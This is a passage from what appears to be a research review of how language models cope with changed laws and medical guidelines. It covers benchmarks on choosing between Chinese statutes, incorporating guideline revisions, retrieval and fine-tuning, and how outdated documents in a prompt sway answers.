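The main comparison covers nine models. The table gives their scores under the standard prompt with reasoning on, which means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For models with more than one reasoning level, the table gives the score at the highest level tested.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
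| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Every model scored at least 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when an earlier statute did. Old-to-new errors made up 69% to 94% of the weighted errors across models, so the models usually found the right area of law but cited the Code instead of the earlier statute. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal data, had a similar gap to the general models.

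A model that always cited the Code without checking dates would score well on new-law cases and zero on old-law ones. Claude Opus 4.6's scores come very close to this pattern, so its 0.82 is not evidence that it checked when the events took place.

Each score is an average over four runs, and each run used 100 cases from each part of the benchmark. The runs could share cases, so a score rests on at most 400 cases from each part, and any one model's result used fewer than 2% of the 51,956 judgments. The smallest gap in the table, 0.46, is far too large to be due to sampling, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between models mean very little.

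The researchers later added newer models, and the gap narrowed but did not close. On old-law cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.41 at best, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.32. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to medium effort raised its score on old-law cases from 0.12 to 0.41, but lowered its score on new-law cases, which the Code governs, from 0.79 to 0.68.

How much this matters to users depends on what they ask. Someone who asks in late 2026 about a contract signed last month needs the Code, and a model that always picks the Code will be right. The benchmark samples old and new cases equally, so it doesn't estimate how often a typical user would get the wrong law. The risk falls on people with a long-running loan or an unsettled estate, who are also the least likely to know that an older law applies.

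### Knowing the versions and choosing one

To check whether the models erred because they didn't know the old laws, the researchers showed each model the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. The models scored between 0.88 and 1.00 on 50 such questions, where guessing would score about 0.5.

A second set of 16 questions covered the transitional rules. In one, the parties to a contract made before 2021 dispute its performance after that date, and the model has to say whether the Code or the old law applies. The researchers report that the models showed substantial knowledge here too. They conclude that the models have the knowledge they need but fail to use it when they read a case.

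These tests, in which a model recognizes a passage and picks between two labels, are much easier than recalling, from a page of facts, which statute was in force. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese law, includes a test that is closer to recall. The model receives the name of a law and a date, and has to state which version was in force on that day, without a list of options. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 61% of 452 questions correctly. GPT-5.4, which is also among the nine models above, got 60% without reasoning and 59% with it.

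GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched on, both got more than 90% right on the same benchmark when they were given a version and asked only whether it was in force on a given date. Models appear to be much more accurate about versions when the question names one.

On average, 85% of the errors in the open-ended task had the right law but the wrong version label, such as the wrong year of an amendment. In 60% of its errors of this kind, GPT-5.4 without reasoning left the label off, which under the test's conventions means the original version. Some of these answers may reflect carelessness about the format rather than ignorance. With reasoning, the share of missing labels fell to 30%, but the share of labels made up for versions that have none rose from 8% to 19%.

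Li and colleagues asked about successive amendments of the same law, whose titles often differ only by year. The widow's case requires an easier distinction, between the Succession Law and the Civil Code. Li and colleagues' result therefore makes "models know the versions" too broad a summary, without refuting the claim that models know more than they use. The better evidence for that claim comes from what happened when the researchers reminded the models to think about time.

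### More reasoning helps some models and hurts others

If the models have the knowledge and merely answer too quickly, more reasoning should help. It helped GPT-5.4, whose score on old-law cases rose from 0.02 with reasoning off to 0.08, 0.20 and 0.24 as the effort setting went up. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 at all four of its settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly moved from 0.14.

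The study tested six models with and without reasoning. Four did better with reasoning, and two did worse. Qwen3-30B declined the most. Its direct-answer version scored 0.29, and its reasoning version scored 0.02. Among the newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at medium reasoning effort and fell back to 0.33 at maximum effort.

The researchers also compared old-law accuracy with scores on three tests, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. They therefore argue that better general reasoning does not consistently lead to better choices between laws.

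That may be true, but the correlations are weak support for it because they rest on only 13 model settings, or 10 for programming. One setting, the direct-answer version of Qwen3-30B, has nearly the lowest score on Humanity's Last Exam and the highest on old-law cases. Excluding this setting alone raises the correlation with that exam from 0.16 to about 0.40.

### Two hints

The researchers then changed the instructions that come before the case and left everything else as it was. They tried two versions.

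The weak hint is an instruction to answer factually and to consider when the events took place, the law's "temporal effect" and whether retroactivity is an issue. It doesn't state any rule, so it wouldn't help a model with no knowledge of non-retroactivity choose the right law.

The strong hint repeats this and adds that, as a basic principle, the new law is not retroactive, so the model should take particular care to check whether the timing of the facts calls for the old law. It then lists the exceptions: the new law may apply retroactively where it protects people's rights better or where the old law had no provision, and a court may use specific new provisions in its reasoning. The hint contains nothing about the individual case.

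The table shows accuracy on old-law cases. The second column gives the change from no hint to the strong hint with reasoning off, for the models the study tested this way.

| Model | Reasoning off: no hint → strong | Reasoning on: no hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
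| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.29 → 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| LegalOne-8B | | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With reasoning on, the average over the nine models rises from 0.09 to 0.34 with the weak hint and to 0.39 with the strong one. Most of the gain comes from the simple reminder, and the legal explanation adds little. This is the study's best evidence that the models already had much of the relevant knowledge. Without a hint, they either did not check when the events took place or did not use that date to decide which law applied.

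The reminder helps much less with models that answer directly, and the direct-answer version of Qwen3-30B got worse with it. That seems reasonable, since a model told to consider the dates still has to compare them with the dates of the laws, and to do that it needs to reason before it answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the least. Even with the strong hint, it missed about five in six of the required old laws, and it scored no higher than 0.19 at lower effort settings. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, since every model scored at least 0.88 on recognizing versions. A firm that has tested such an instruction on one model can't assume it will work on another.

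However, the researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, which is a serious gap. A model that responded to the hint by always citing the old statutes would score well on those cases but fail every case that the Code governs. The strong hint directs attention to the old law, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results without any hint show that gains on old-law cases can come with losses on new-law ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models defaulting to the old law instead of the new one. Running the hinted prompts on new-law cases would settle this with little extra work.

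Even taken at face value, the hints close less than half of the gap. The models average 0.78 on new-law cases, where they rarely lose points by choosing the wrong version and most of the missing points probably come from laws they left out. A realistic target for old-law cases is therefore about 0.78, not 1.0, and the models average half that target with hints.

### Measuring hesitation

The researchers wanted to know why a reminder worked so well. They suspected that the models cited the newest law by default, without considering an alternative. If so, a reminder should make the models less certain at the points in their reasoning where they discuss versions of the law.

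A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible tokens. If the model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, the entropy is about 0.69. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.06.

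The researchers picked out the places in each chain of reasoning that name a law or use a phrase such as "entry into force". They fed the finished text back through the model to get the probabilities at those places, and averaged the entropy. This requires access to all of a model's probabilities, so they could do it only for four open models running on their own machines.

| Model | Entropy: no hint, weak, strong | Accuracy: no hint, weak, strong |
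|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.32, 0.43, 0.46 | 0.02, 0.37, 0.45 |
| Qwen3-80B | 1.15, 1.19, 1.21 | 0.05, 0.46, 0.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24, 0.25, 0.27 | 0.16, 0.52, 0.52 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.15, 0.16, 0.17 | 0.09, 0.28, 0.30 |

Both hints raised entropy and accuracy in all four models, which fits the idea that the hints made the models reconsider. But the increases in entropy were small except in Qwen3-30B, and their size did not correspond to the size of the gains in accuracy. With the weak hint, Qwen3-235B's accuracy more than tripled while its entropy rose by less than 0.02.

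Another, more ordinary explanation is that the hint changes which sentences are measured. A model that has just read an instruction about retroactivity will write more about it, and sentences that weigh two laws may be harder to predict than sentences that name one, whether or not the weighing leads to the right answer.

The accuracy figures for Qwen3-235B differ from those in the previous table for another reason, the way the model was run. With the same weak hint, prompts and settings, it scored 0.33 through an online service and 0.52 when the researchers ran it themselves. How a provider runs a model can evidently affect accuracy as much as the wording of a hint does.

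The researchers suggest that the habit may come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for reaching correct answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Such training can narrow the range of reasoning a model tries, and the newest law is an obvious choice. They acknowledge that their evidence is only behavioral and that testing the idea would require changing the training.

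## Clinical guidelines: the update is supplied and only partly applied

In the German and Chinese studies, many answers were wrong because the model used the wrong version of the law. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* by giving models both an old medical recommendation and the passage of the newer guideline that changes it, then asking for the updated recommendation. The models nearly always picked up the change but often left part of it out.

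### Building 1,709 revisions

Medical societies publish their guidelines in dated editions, so researchers can compare the old and new advice on the same question. Zeng and colleagues built the ChronoEvo benchmark from 3,411 series of guideline versions that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, had assembled from a public archive of medical papers. GPT-5 picked out the documents that directly revised an earlier one, compared the full texts of 379 pairs and listed 1,849 changed recommendations. It then rechecked each change against both guidelines, and 1,709 passed.

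Guan and colleagues give an example of such a change. Some rectal tumors disappear after the treatment given before surgery, and doctors can then monitor the patient instead of operating, which is called watch and wait. A 2021 Spanish guideline did not formally recommend this approach and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. Under the 2025 edition, doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

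ChronoEvo sorts the changes into 12 kinds. The largest group is 541 recommendations that the older guideline lacked. The rest are removals (75), replacements (73), wider patient groups (104), narrower patient groups (65), changes to strength or certainty (149), thresholds (116), doses or schedules (152), diagnosis (177), monitoring (76) or procedures (164), and other changes (17).

The study has three conditions:

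- **Closed-book:** the model receives only the clinical topic and has to give the current recommendation from memory.
- **Prior-only:** it also receives the old recommendation and its year.
- **Full-evidence:** it receives the topic, the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, with both years, and has to update the recommendation "directly and concisely".

The grades below all come from the full-evidence condition, where the model has nothing to look up and no version to choose.

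### Picking up a change and carrying it through

GPT-5 also graded the answers, yes or no, on each of three criteria. *Revision recognition* means the answer reflects the main direction or meaning of the change. *Clinical correctness* means the answer is consistent with the current recommendation. *Full incorporation* means the answer contains every clinically important part of the revision, including who it applies to, any threshold or dose, and how strongly the guideline recommends it.

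GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, recognized 98.0% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%. The researchers call this difference of 20.1 percentage points the recognition–incorporation gap. It amounts to about 340 of the 1,709 answers.

| Model | Recognition | Full incorporation | Gap (points) | Clinically correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 77.9% | 20.1 | 91.6% |
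| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1% | 76.5% | 20.6 | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 | 89.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 67.5% | 26.4 | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 62.3% | 29.0 | 82.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 60.4% | 33.7 | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 58.5% | 32.3 | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 58.2% | 31.6 | 78.0% |
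| Mistral-Small-24B | 91.9% | 57.7% | 34.2 | 80.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 55.1% | 37.4 | 86.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 88.9% | 53.8% | 35.1 | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 50.7% | 36.7 | 74.0% |

Larger models in a family usually scored better on all three criteria, but the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount in any family. Medical training did not close it either, since both MedGemma models had gaps above 33 points.

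Full incorporation is a much stricter criterion than recognition, so some gap between them was inevitable. The instruction to be concise probably widened it. In Qwen3-4B's answers, the odds of full incorporation roughly halved when the new recommendation was one standard deviation longer. The reference answers may also contain details that the models never saw, since GPT-5 checked them against the whole guideline and the models received only passages from it. Gemma-3-12B has the widest gap in the table but the highest clinical correctness of any model outside the GPT-5.6 family, so a wide gap can reflect short answers as much as bad advice.

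Clinical correctness is therefore the better indicator of harm. With the right passage in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a clinically wrong recommendation about one time in 12, and Qwen3-4B did so about one time in five.

An orthopedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon reviewed 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's grades and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found that 277 answers recognized the revision and 156 fully incorporated it, a gap of 40.3 percentage points. They judged 238 answers clinically correct. Of the 144 answers that didn't fully incorporate the revision, 61 were clinically wrong and 83 were acceptable but incomplete. The sample's rates don't describe the whole benchmark because it included 50 cases added from selected kinds of change, 20 of them replacements.

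GPT-5 and the physicians agreed in 85% of these cases on whether an answer fully incorporated the update. GPT-5 was more lenient, passing 57% of the answers while the physicians passed 52%. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap was 31.4 points instead of 32.3. Neither check rules out an advantage for the three GPT-5.6 models, whose developer also made the model that wrote the reference answers.

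### What was wrong with the incomplete answers

GPT-5 gave each answer one of 14 labels, including "fully correct". The table illustrates seven of the error labels with made-up answers to the rectal cancer question.

| Label | Example | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale prior retained | Reserve watch and wait for trials and individually selected patients. | This is the 2021 advice |
| Hybrid old and new | Present watch and wait as an option, but only within a trial. | It joins the new offer to the old restriction |
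| Partial revision | Watch and wait is no longer confined to trials. | It lifts the old limit without telling doctors to present the option |
| Critical qualifier omitted | Present watch and wait as an option after the initial treatment. | It would include patients who still have a tumor |
| Minor omission | Present it as an option after a well-documented complete response. | It leaves out how the outcomes compare with surgery |
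| Wrong strength or certainty | Watch and wait should replace surgery for these patients. | It turns an option into the preferred treatment |
| Unsupported addition | Present it as an option, with a scan every three months. | The passage sets no such interval |

The remaining labels cover a change in the wrong direction, the wrong replacement, errors in the patient group, threshold or dose, and other substantive errors. Of all the labels, an unsupported addition is the closest to an invented answer. Omitting a qualifier may be the most dangerous error in practice, because every word of the answer comes from the current guideline and a doctor who checks it will find the sentence there.

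Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, about 100 in all, kept superseded guidance, and 4.5% mixed incompatible old and new elements, while 41.5% were incomplete. The first two faults together affected at most 10.4% of answers, so at least about three-quarters of the incomplete answers contained nothing outdated. Zeng and colleagues list minor omissions, omitted qualifiers, wrong strength, partial revisions and wrong patient groups as the common errors. Supplying the new text therefore removes most outdated answers, but the answers that replace them are often incomplete. Similarly, in the German results, the outcome was right far more often than the reasoning.

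Old advice survived more often when the guideline changed an existing recommendation than when it made an addition. Retention was 10.7% for changes in strength or certainty, 10.6% for wider patient groups and 9.2% for narrower ones, compared with 3.0% for additions. After adjustment for length, wording and the years between editions, the odds of retention were 4.4 times as high for changes in strength as for additions. The odds were also significantly higher for changes in procedures, at 2.6 times those for additions.

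The comparison with additions exaggerates the contrast because an entirely new recommendation has little old advice to retain. The 10.7% also represents only about 16 answers, so the estimate of 4.4 is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 10.5). Still, the result is plausible because "may be considered" and "should be offered" can appear in otherwise identical sentences, and a model can easily keep the old strength of recommendation.

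Replacements had the widest gap between recognition and full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of replacements but fully incorporated 41.1%, while it fully incorporated 72.0% of removals. Full incorporation differed significantly only between these two categories, and the overall variation among the 12 kinds was not significant.

### A prompt that stresses the revision

If models give the old recommendation too much weight, an instruction to prioritize the new evidence should help. Zeng and colleagues added such an instruction and ran Qwen3-4B on the same 1,709 cases.

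| Outcome | Standard prompt | Prompt stressing the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated advice retained | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Old and new mixed | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Fully incorporated | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The first three changes are statistically significant, but the rise in full incorporation is not. The gap stayed at about 32 points. That makes sense, because an instruction to prefer the new text over the old can only fix answers where the two conflict, and most of the incomplete answers had left something out.

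The reminder to consider dates helped more in the Chinese study because the models there had to choose between two laws. An instruction to list every condition, dose and patient group before answering would address omissions more directly. It might also work better with a model that reasons before it answers, but the researchers ran Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off.

### Past guidelines, from memory and by search

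ChronoEvo gives the model the right passage, whereas Guan and colleagues tested what models recall without it and whether agents with search tools can find it. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each naming a guideline and its year. One option matches the current edition, one matches an earlier edition, two match neither, and the last is "I do not know".

The researchers asked one question twice, changing only the year. It describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, signs of diabetes and a fatty liver. The 2022 Korean guideline sets the threshold for obesity at an index of 25, so she is not obese under it. The 2024 guideline also considers waist size and related illness, which gives her a diagnosis of clinical obesity.

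Across models, accuracy on the earlier editions was 25% to 54% of accuracy on the current ones. This is a clear case of recency bias, because each question states the year and the model doesn't have to work it out. Part of the drop may come from how the questions were made, since a language model wrote the cases to test the newer guideline, and details such as the waist measurement may point toward the newer answer.

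Models were not reliably up to date either. GPT-5 chose the current option 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Accuracy declined steadily as guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping suddenly at the knowledge cutoff. This fits the earlier finding that older text has had more time to spread through the training data.

In a further test, the researchers took guidelines with exactly two editions and asked the model whether it agreed with the old statement and with the new one for each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time in only 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. But the scoring requires a "yes" to the old statement in every year before the update, including any years before the older edition existed, so a model that sensibly answered "no" for those years would not fit the ideal pattern.

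Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to medical search through ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical tools, and through Biomni, a ready-made research agent.

| Model | Search system | Current edition | Earlier edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
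| | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

GPT-5 with ToolUniverse gained the most from search, improving by 14 points on earlier editions of the guidelines, but it still missed nearly half of them. GPT-5 did worse on current guidelines with Biomni than without it.

The researchers blame conflicts among the retrieved documents and publish the log of one failure. The question was about follow-up after drug treatment for a rare digestive-tract tumor, under a 2022 Spanish guideline. The agent ran several searches and found the guideline's record, but as far as the log shows, it obtained only the abstract, which gives no follow-up schedule, and a garbled fragment of a sentence about follow-up from a search snippet. A simpler explanation for this failure is that the agent found the right document but never read the recommendation.

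Abstracts also gave limited help in the study by Vladika and colleagues, which used a set of questions from Cochrane reviews called MedRevQA and a subset called MedChangeQA, containing the questions whose verdicts had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, while a 2019 update found that they may, though the benefit could be small. The researchers added the abstract of the first PubMed search result to each question. F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, rose by 3 to 16 points in five models, but none scored above 43. The first result may not be the latest review, and outdated documents can cause a model to give a wrong answer to a medical question it would otherwise get right.

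### Putting the update into the weights

If search is unreliable, a hospital might prefer to add the new guideline to the model itself. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, while knowledge editing tries to change individual facts, usually by altering selected weights directly.

An early test of fine-tuning had discouraging results. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 125 real changes in medical guidance and trained five commercial models through their developers' fine-tuning services. They trained each model on 50 questions that it had not answered according to the new guidance, then tested it on the same questions and on short patient cases that required the same rules.

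GPT-4o mini did best, answering 96% of the trained questions and 54% of the patient cases correctly. GPT-4o scored 72% and 30%. Two Gemini 1.5 models learned at most 26% of the trained questions. In one case, GPT-4o could state that the age for routine vaccination against the respiratory virus RSV had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

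Fine-tuning worked better in a newer study, at least for a small model. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) updated Qwen3-4B with recommendations it had rejected from US cancer guidelines. They tested it on 1,992 cases of cancer staging (classifying how far a tumor has spread) and on HealthBench Professional, a set of realistic conversations with clinicians.

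| Method | Cancer staging | General clinical score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, short answers | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Knowledge editing (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| Knowledge editing (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

The best training format was the extended matching question, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers. It worked better than one case at a time, possibly because the model has to tell similar recommendations apart. Trained this way, the small model came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% on staging without any update.

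The table seems to favor fine-tuning over retrieval, but the retrieved passages may often have been irrelevant, because staging a tumor is a different task from stating a revised recommendation. Retrieval's low general score is also easier to fix, because a developer can switch retrieval off for questions that don't need it.

Editing did poorly in an earlier medical test too. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested six updating methods, five of them forms of editing, on exam questions that three small models had each answered wrongly. Most methods corrected fewer than half of these errors, although researchers had reported over 90% on general facts. On one set, the editing method AlphaEdit corrected 44% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and 31% of related questions set in new clinical situations, but the model then failed 13% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.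 Editing in an explanation written by the model, instead of the bare answer, raised performance by up to 11.3%. These edits filled gaps in exam knowledge, so the results don't show how well editing replaces an old guideline with a new one.

Guidelines also change more than once, and a test with a single round of updates can't show the effect of repeated changes. Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested this in *RAG or Learning?* with 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, on general subjects such as company leaders and sports transfers. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends before that period.

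| Method | Facts before 2024 | One dated fact | Several dates combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% |
| Knowledge editing (ROME) | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Knowledge editing (WISE) | 47% | 11% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 35% | 71% | 4% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% |

LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, taught the model single facts fairly well. But the model could almost never combine those facts, and it lost some of its older knowledge. Ordinary retrieval did better both on questions about single new facts and on questions that required combining them.

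Its 11% on older facts comes mostly from the setup. The researchers prompted the model to answer only from retrieved facts, and the collection contained none from before 2024. Chronos, their own method, ranks facts by date as well as meaning, arranges them on a timeline and lets the model add earlier events from memory. Without that last step, the GPT-4o version's accuracy on older facts fell from 64% to 6%.

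The editing methods had a more basic problem with facts that change over time. Liu and colleagues used them to add a series of facts with dates about who was the world's richest person, a title that passed between Elon Musk, Bernard Arnault and Jeff Bezos during 2024. When asked who held the title on five dates that year, the model edited with WISE answered "Elon Musk" each time and was right twice. A hospital that updated its assistant this way could have the same trouble when reviewing a treatment decision from 2022, because the latest edit might have overwritten the guideline doctors were following then.

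## When the retrieved document is itself out of date

In the medical tests above, the model usually lacked the new rule and needed a document to supply it. A model can also know the new rule, read an old document and change its answer to match the old rule. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens. Despite the paper's name, nobody tampered with the documents in the study, and each one was correct when its source was published.

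### One old sentence against a correct answer

The benchmark contains 317 reversals, cases in which official advice or a rule changed so that the old answer is now wrong. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. The researchers' examples include the advice on beta-blockers. Doctors once gave these drugs routinely after a heart attack, even when the heart still pumped normally, but newer guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. In law, the US Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision overruled *Chevron*, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

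Each reversal has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. Each document the model is given is only one sentence, with a year and a recommended approach that the researchers took from an official source.

Every model answered first without a document and then with the outdated one. The poisoning rate counts only the questions that the model got right the first time:

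poisoning rate = correct answers that the outdated document turns wrong ÷ answers that were correct without it

GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly by itself. With the outdated sentence in the prompt, it got 74 of those wrong, a poisoning rate of 89%. The rate excludes the few questions it missed at the start, because that sentence can't have caused those errors. An ordinary accuracy score would combine the two kinds of error.

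The rate was much lower elsewhere, at 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though the last two samples are too small to conclude much from. GPT-5.5 followed outdated documents even though it answered at least 92% of the questions in every domain correctly without help.

Any answer other than the current one counts as poisoned, including an evasive one. GPT-4o did the grading and matched the final human labels on 92.5% of 200 answers. In more than half of its errors, it marked an answer as current when the humans had judged it unclear.

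### What the prompt tells the model to do

In the main condition, the prompt called the old sentence the "most current" documentation and told the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge. A model that obeys will give the outdated answer, so one could fairly blame the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues therefore also tested two small models with no instruction and a neutral header that gave only the document's year.

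| Model | Prompt | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Neutral | 37% | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| | Follow the document | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Neutral | 30% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| | Follow the document | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Follow the document | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Follow the document | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

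The neutral rows are the fairer test of the models, and even in those rows an outdated sentence turned 15% to 44% of correct answers into wrong ones. These four models date from 2024. The appendix with GPT-5.5's results doesn't state which prompt the model received, so the instruction may account for much of its 89%.

The two prompts in the table differ in both the header and the instruction, which the researchers varied separately on the medical questions. With the neutral header, adding the instruction raised the rate from 37% to 75% for Qwen and from 30% to 66% for Llama. For each model, 19 correct answers became wrong and no wrong answers became correct. The "most current" label alone raised Qwen's rate to 61% but Llama's only to 34%, and it made no detectable difference when the instruction was present.

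Developers have good reason to write such instructions, since a model that sticks to its documents has less room to invent. The prompt in the German statute study, for example, told models to answer solely from the texts provided. This approach is safe only if the texts are the right ones.

As a control, the researchers gave six models the current sentence instead of the outdated one. All six then answered 86 or 87 of the 87 medical questions correctly, and the sentence corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong without it. So the models can use a document but lack a reliable way to tell which documents to trust. They were somewhat selective, though, because they followed current sentences almost every time but kept some of their correct answers when given outdated sentences. The control covers only medicine and only the "follow" instruction.

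The models showed some ability to tell outdated recommendations from current ones when the researchers asked directly. A separate prompt gave them a recommendation, its date and the date of the question, and asked whether it was current, superseded or uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated recommendations as superseded, but also 39 current ones. Yet when it was given the outdated sentences and asked to answer questions, it got 35 wrong out of the 53 it had known. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations "uncertain" and did no better.

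### The same document on two dates

The current and outdated sentences also differ in content, so a model might prefer one for reasons unrelated to time. To rule this out, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old rule ended. They kept the old document fixed and changed only the date for which the model had to answer.

To illustrate the design with Anna and Ben's deadline, suppose a leaflet from 2024 gives 30 days to appeal. The leaflet is right for a decision made in June 2025 but wrong for one made in March 2026. In the date-only version, the prompt includes the leaflet's date and the date of the question. The other two versions add that the 30-day rule stopped applying on 1 January 2026, one in a sentence and the other in a small table.

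The researchers measured the difference between two rates:

applicability gap = share of old answers while the document is valid − share of old answers after it has lapsed

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always or never trusts the document scores 0. If a model gave the old answer to 40 of the 50 questions while the document was valid and to 34 afterwards, its gap would be 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12.

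| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When given only dates, the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one on 6 and 7 of the 50 items. When the prompt also stated when the old rule ended, Qwen2.5-72B switched on all 50 items in both formats, and Llama-3.1-70B switched on 47 or 50, depending on the format.

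The researchers interpret this as a gap between having information about time and using it. That interpretation is a little harsh, because the date-only prompt doesn't say when the old rule ended. A leaflet from 2024 may still be right in 2026, so a model given only the date can switch to the new rule only if it recalls the change. When the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. In the Chinese cases, a reminder about timing alone helped more, probably because the models had already learned when the Civil Code took effect.

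On either reading, anyone running a retrieval system with a large model needs to supply the date a document's rule ended, because the publication date gives only the document's age. The small models often failed even with the end date, so the remedy also depends on the model.

### Swapping internal states

Ahmed and colleagues also looked inside the open models. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises that list in dozens of successive layers. Researchers can read these internal states and copy a state from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

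The experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one and had lapsed in the other. Copying the model's internal state at the question's date from the valid prompt into the run on the lapsed one shifted the model's preference back to the old answer, by 23.1 logits in Qwen2.5-72B and 7.8 in Llama-3.1-70B. A logit is the raw score a model gives an option before it converts scores into probabilities, and a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds between two options by about 2,500. Copying the state at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by less than 0.05 logits.

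The size of the swing is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers made this swap at the first layer. Replacing the state of the date there is nearly the same as retyping the date in the prompt, so the swap should reproduce the date's whole effect, as it did.

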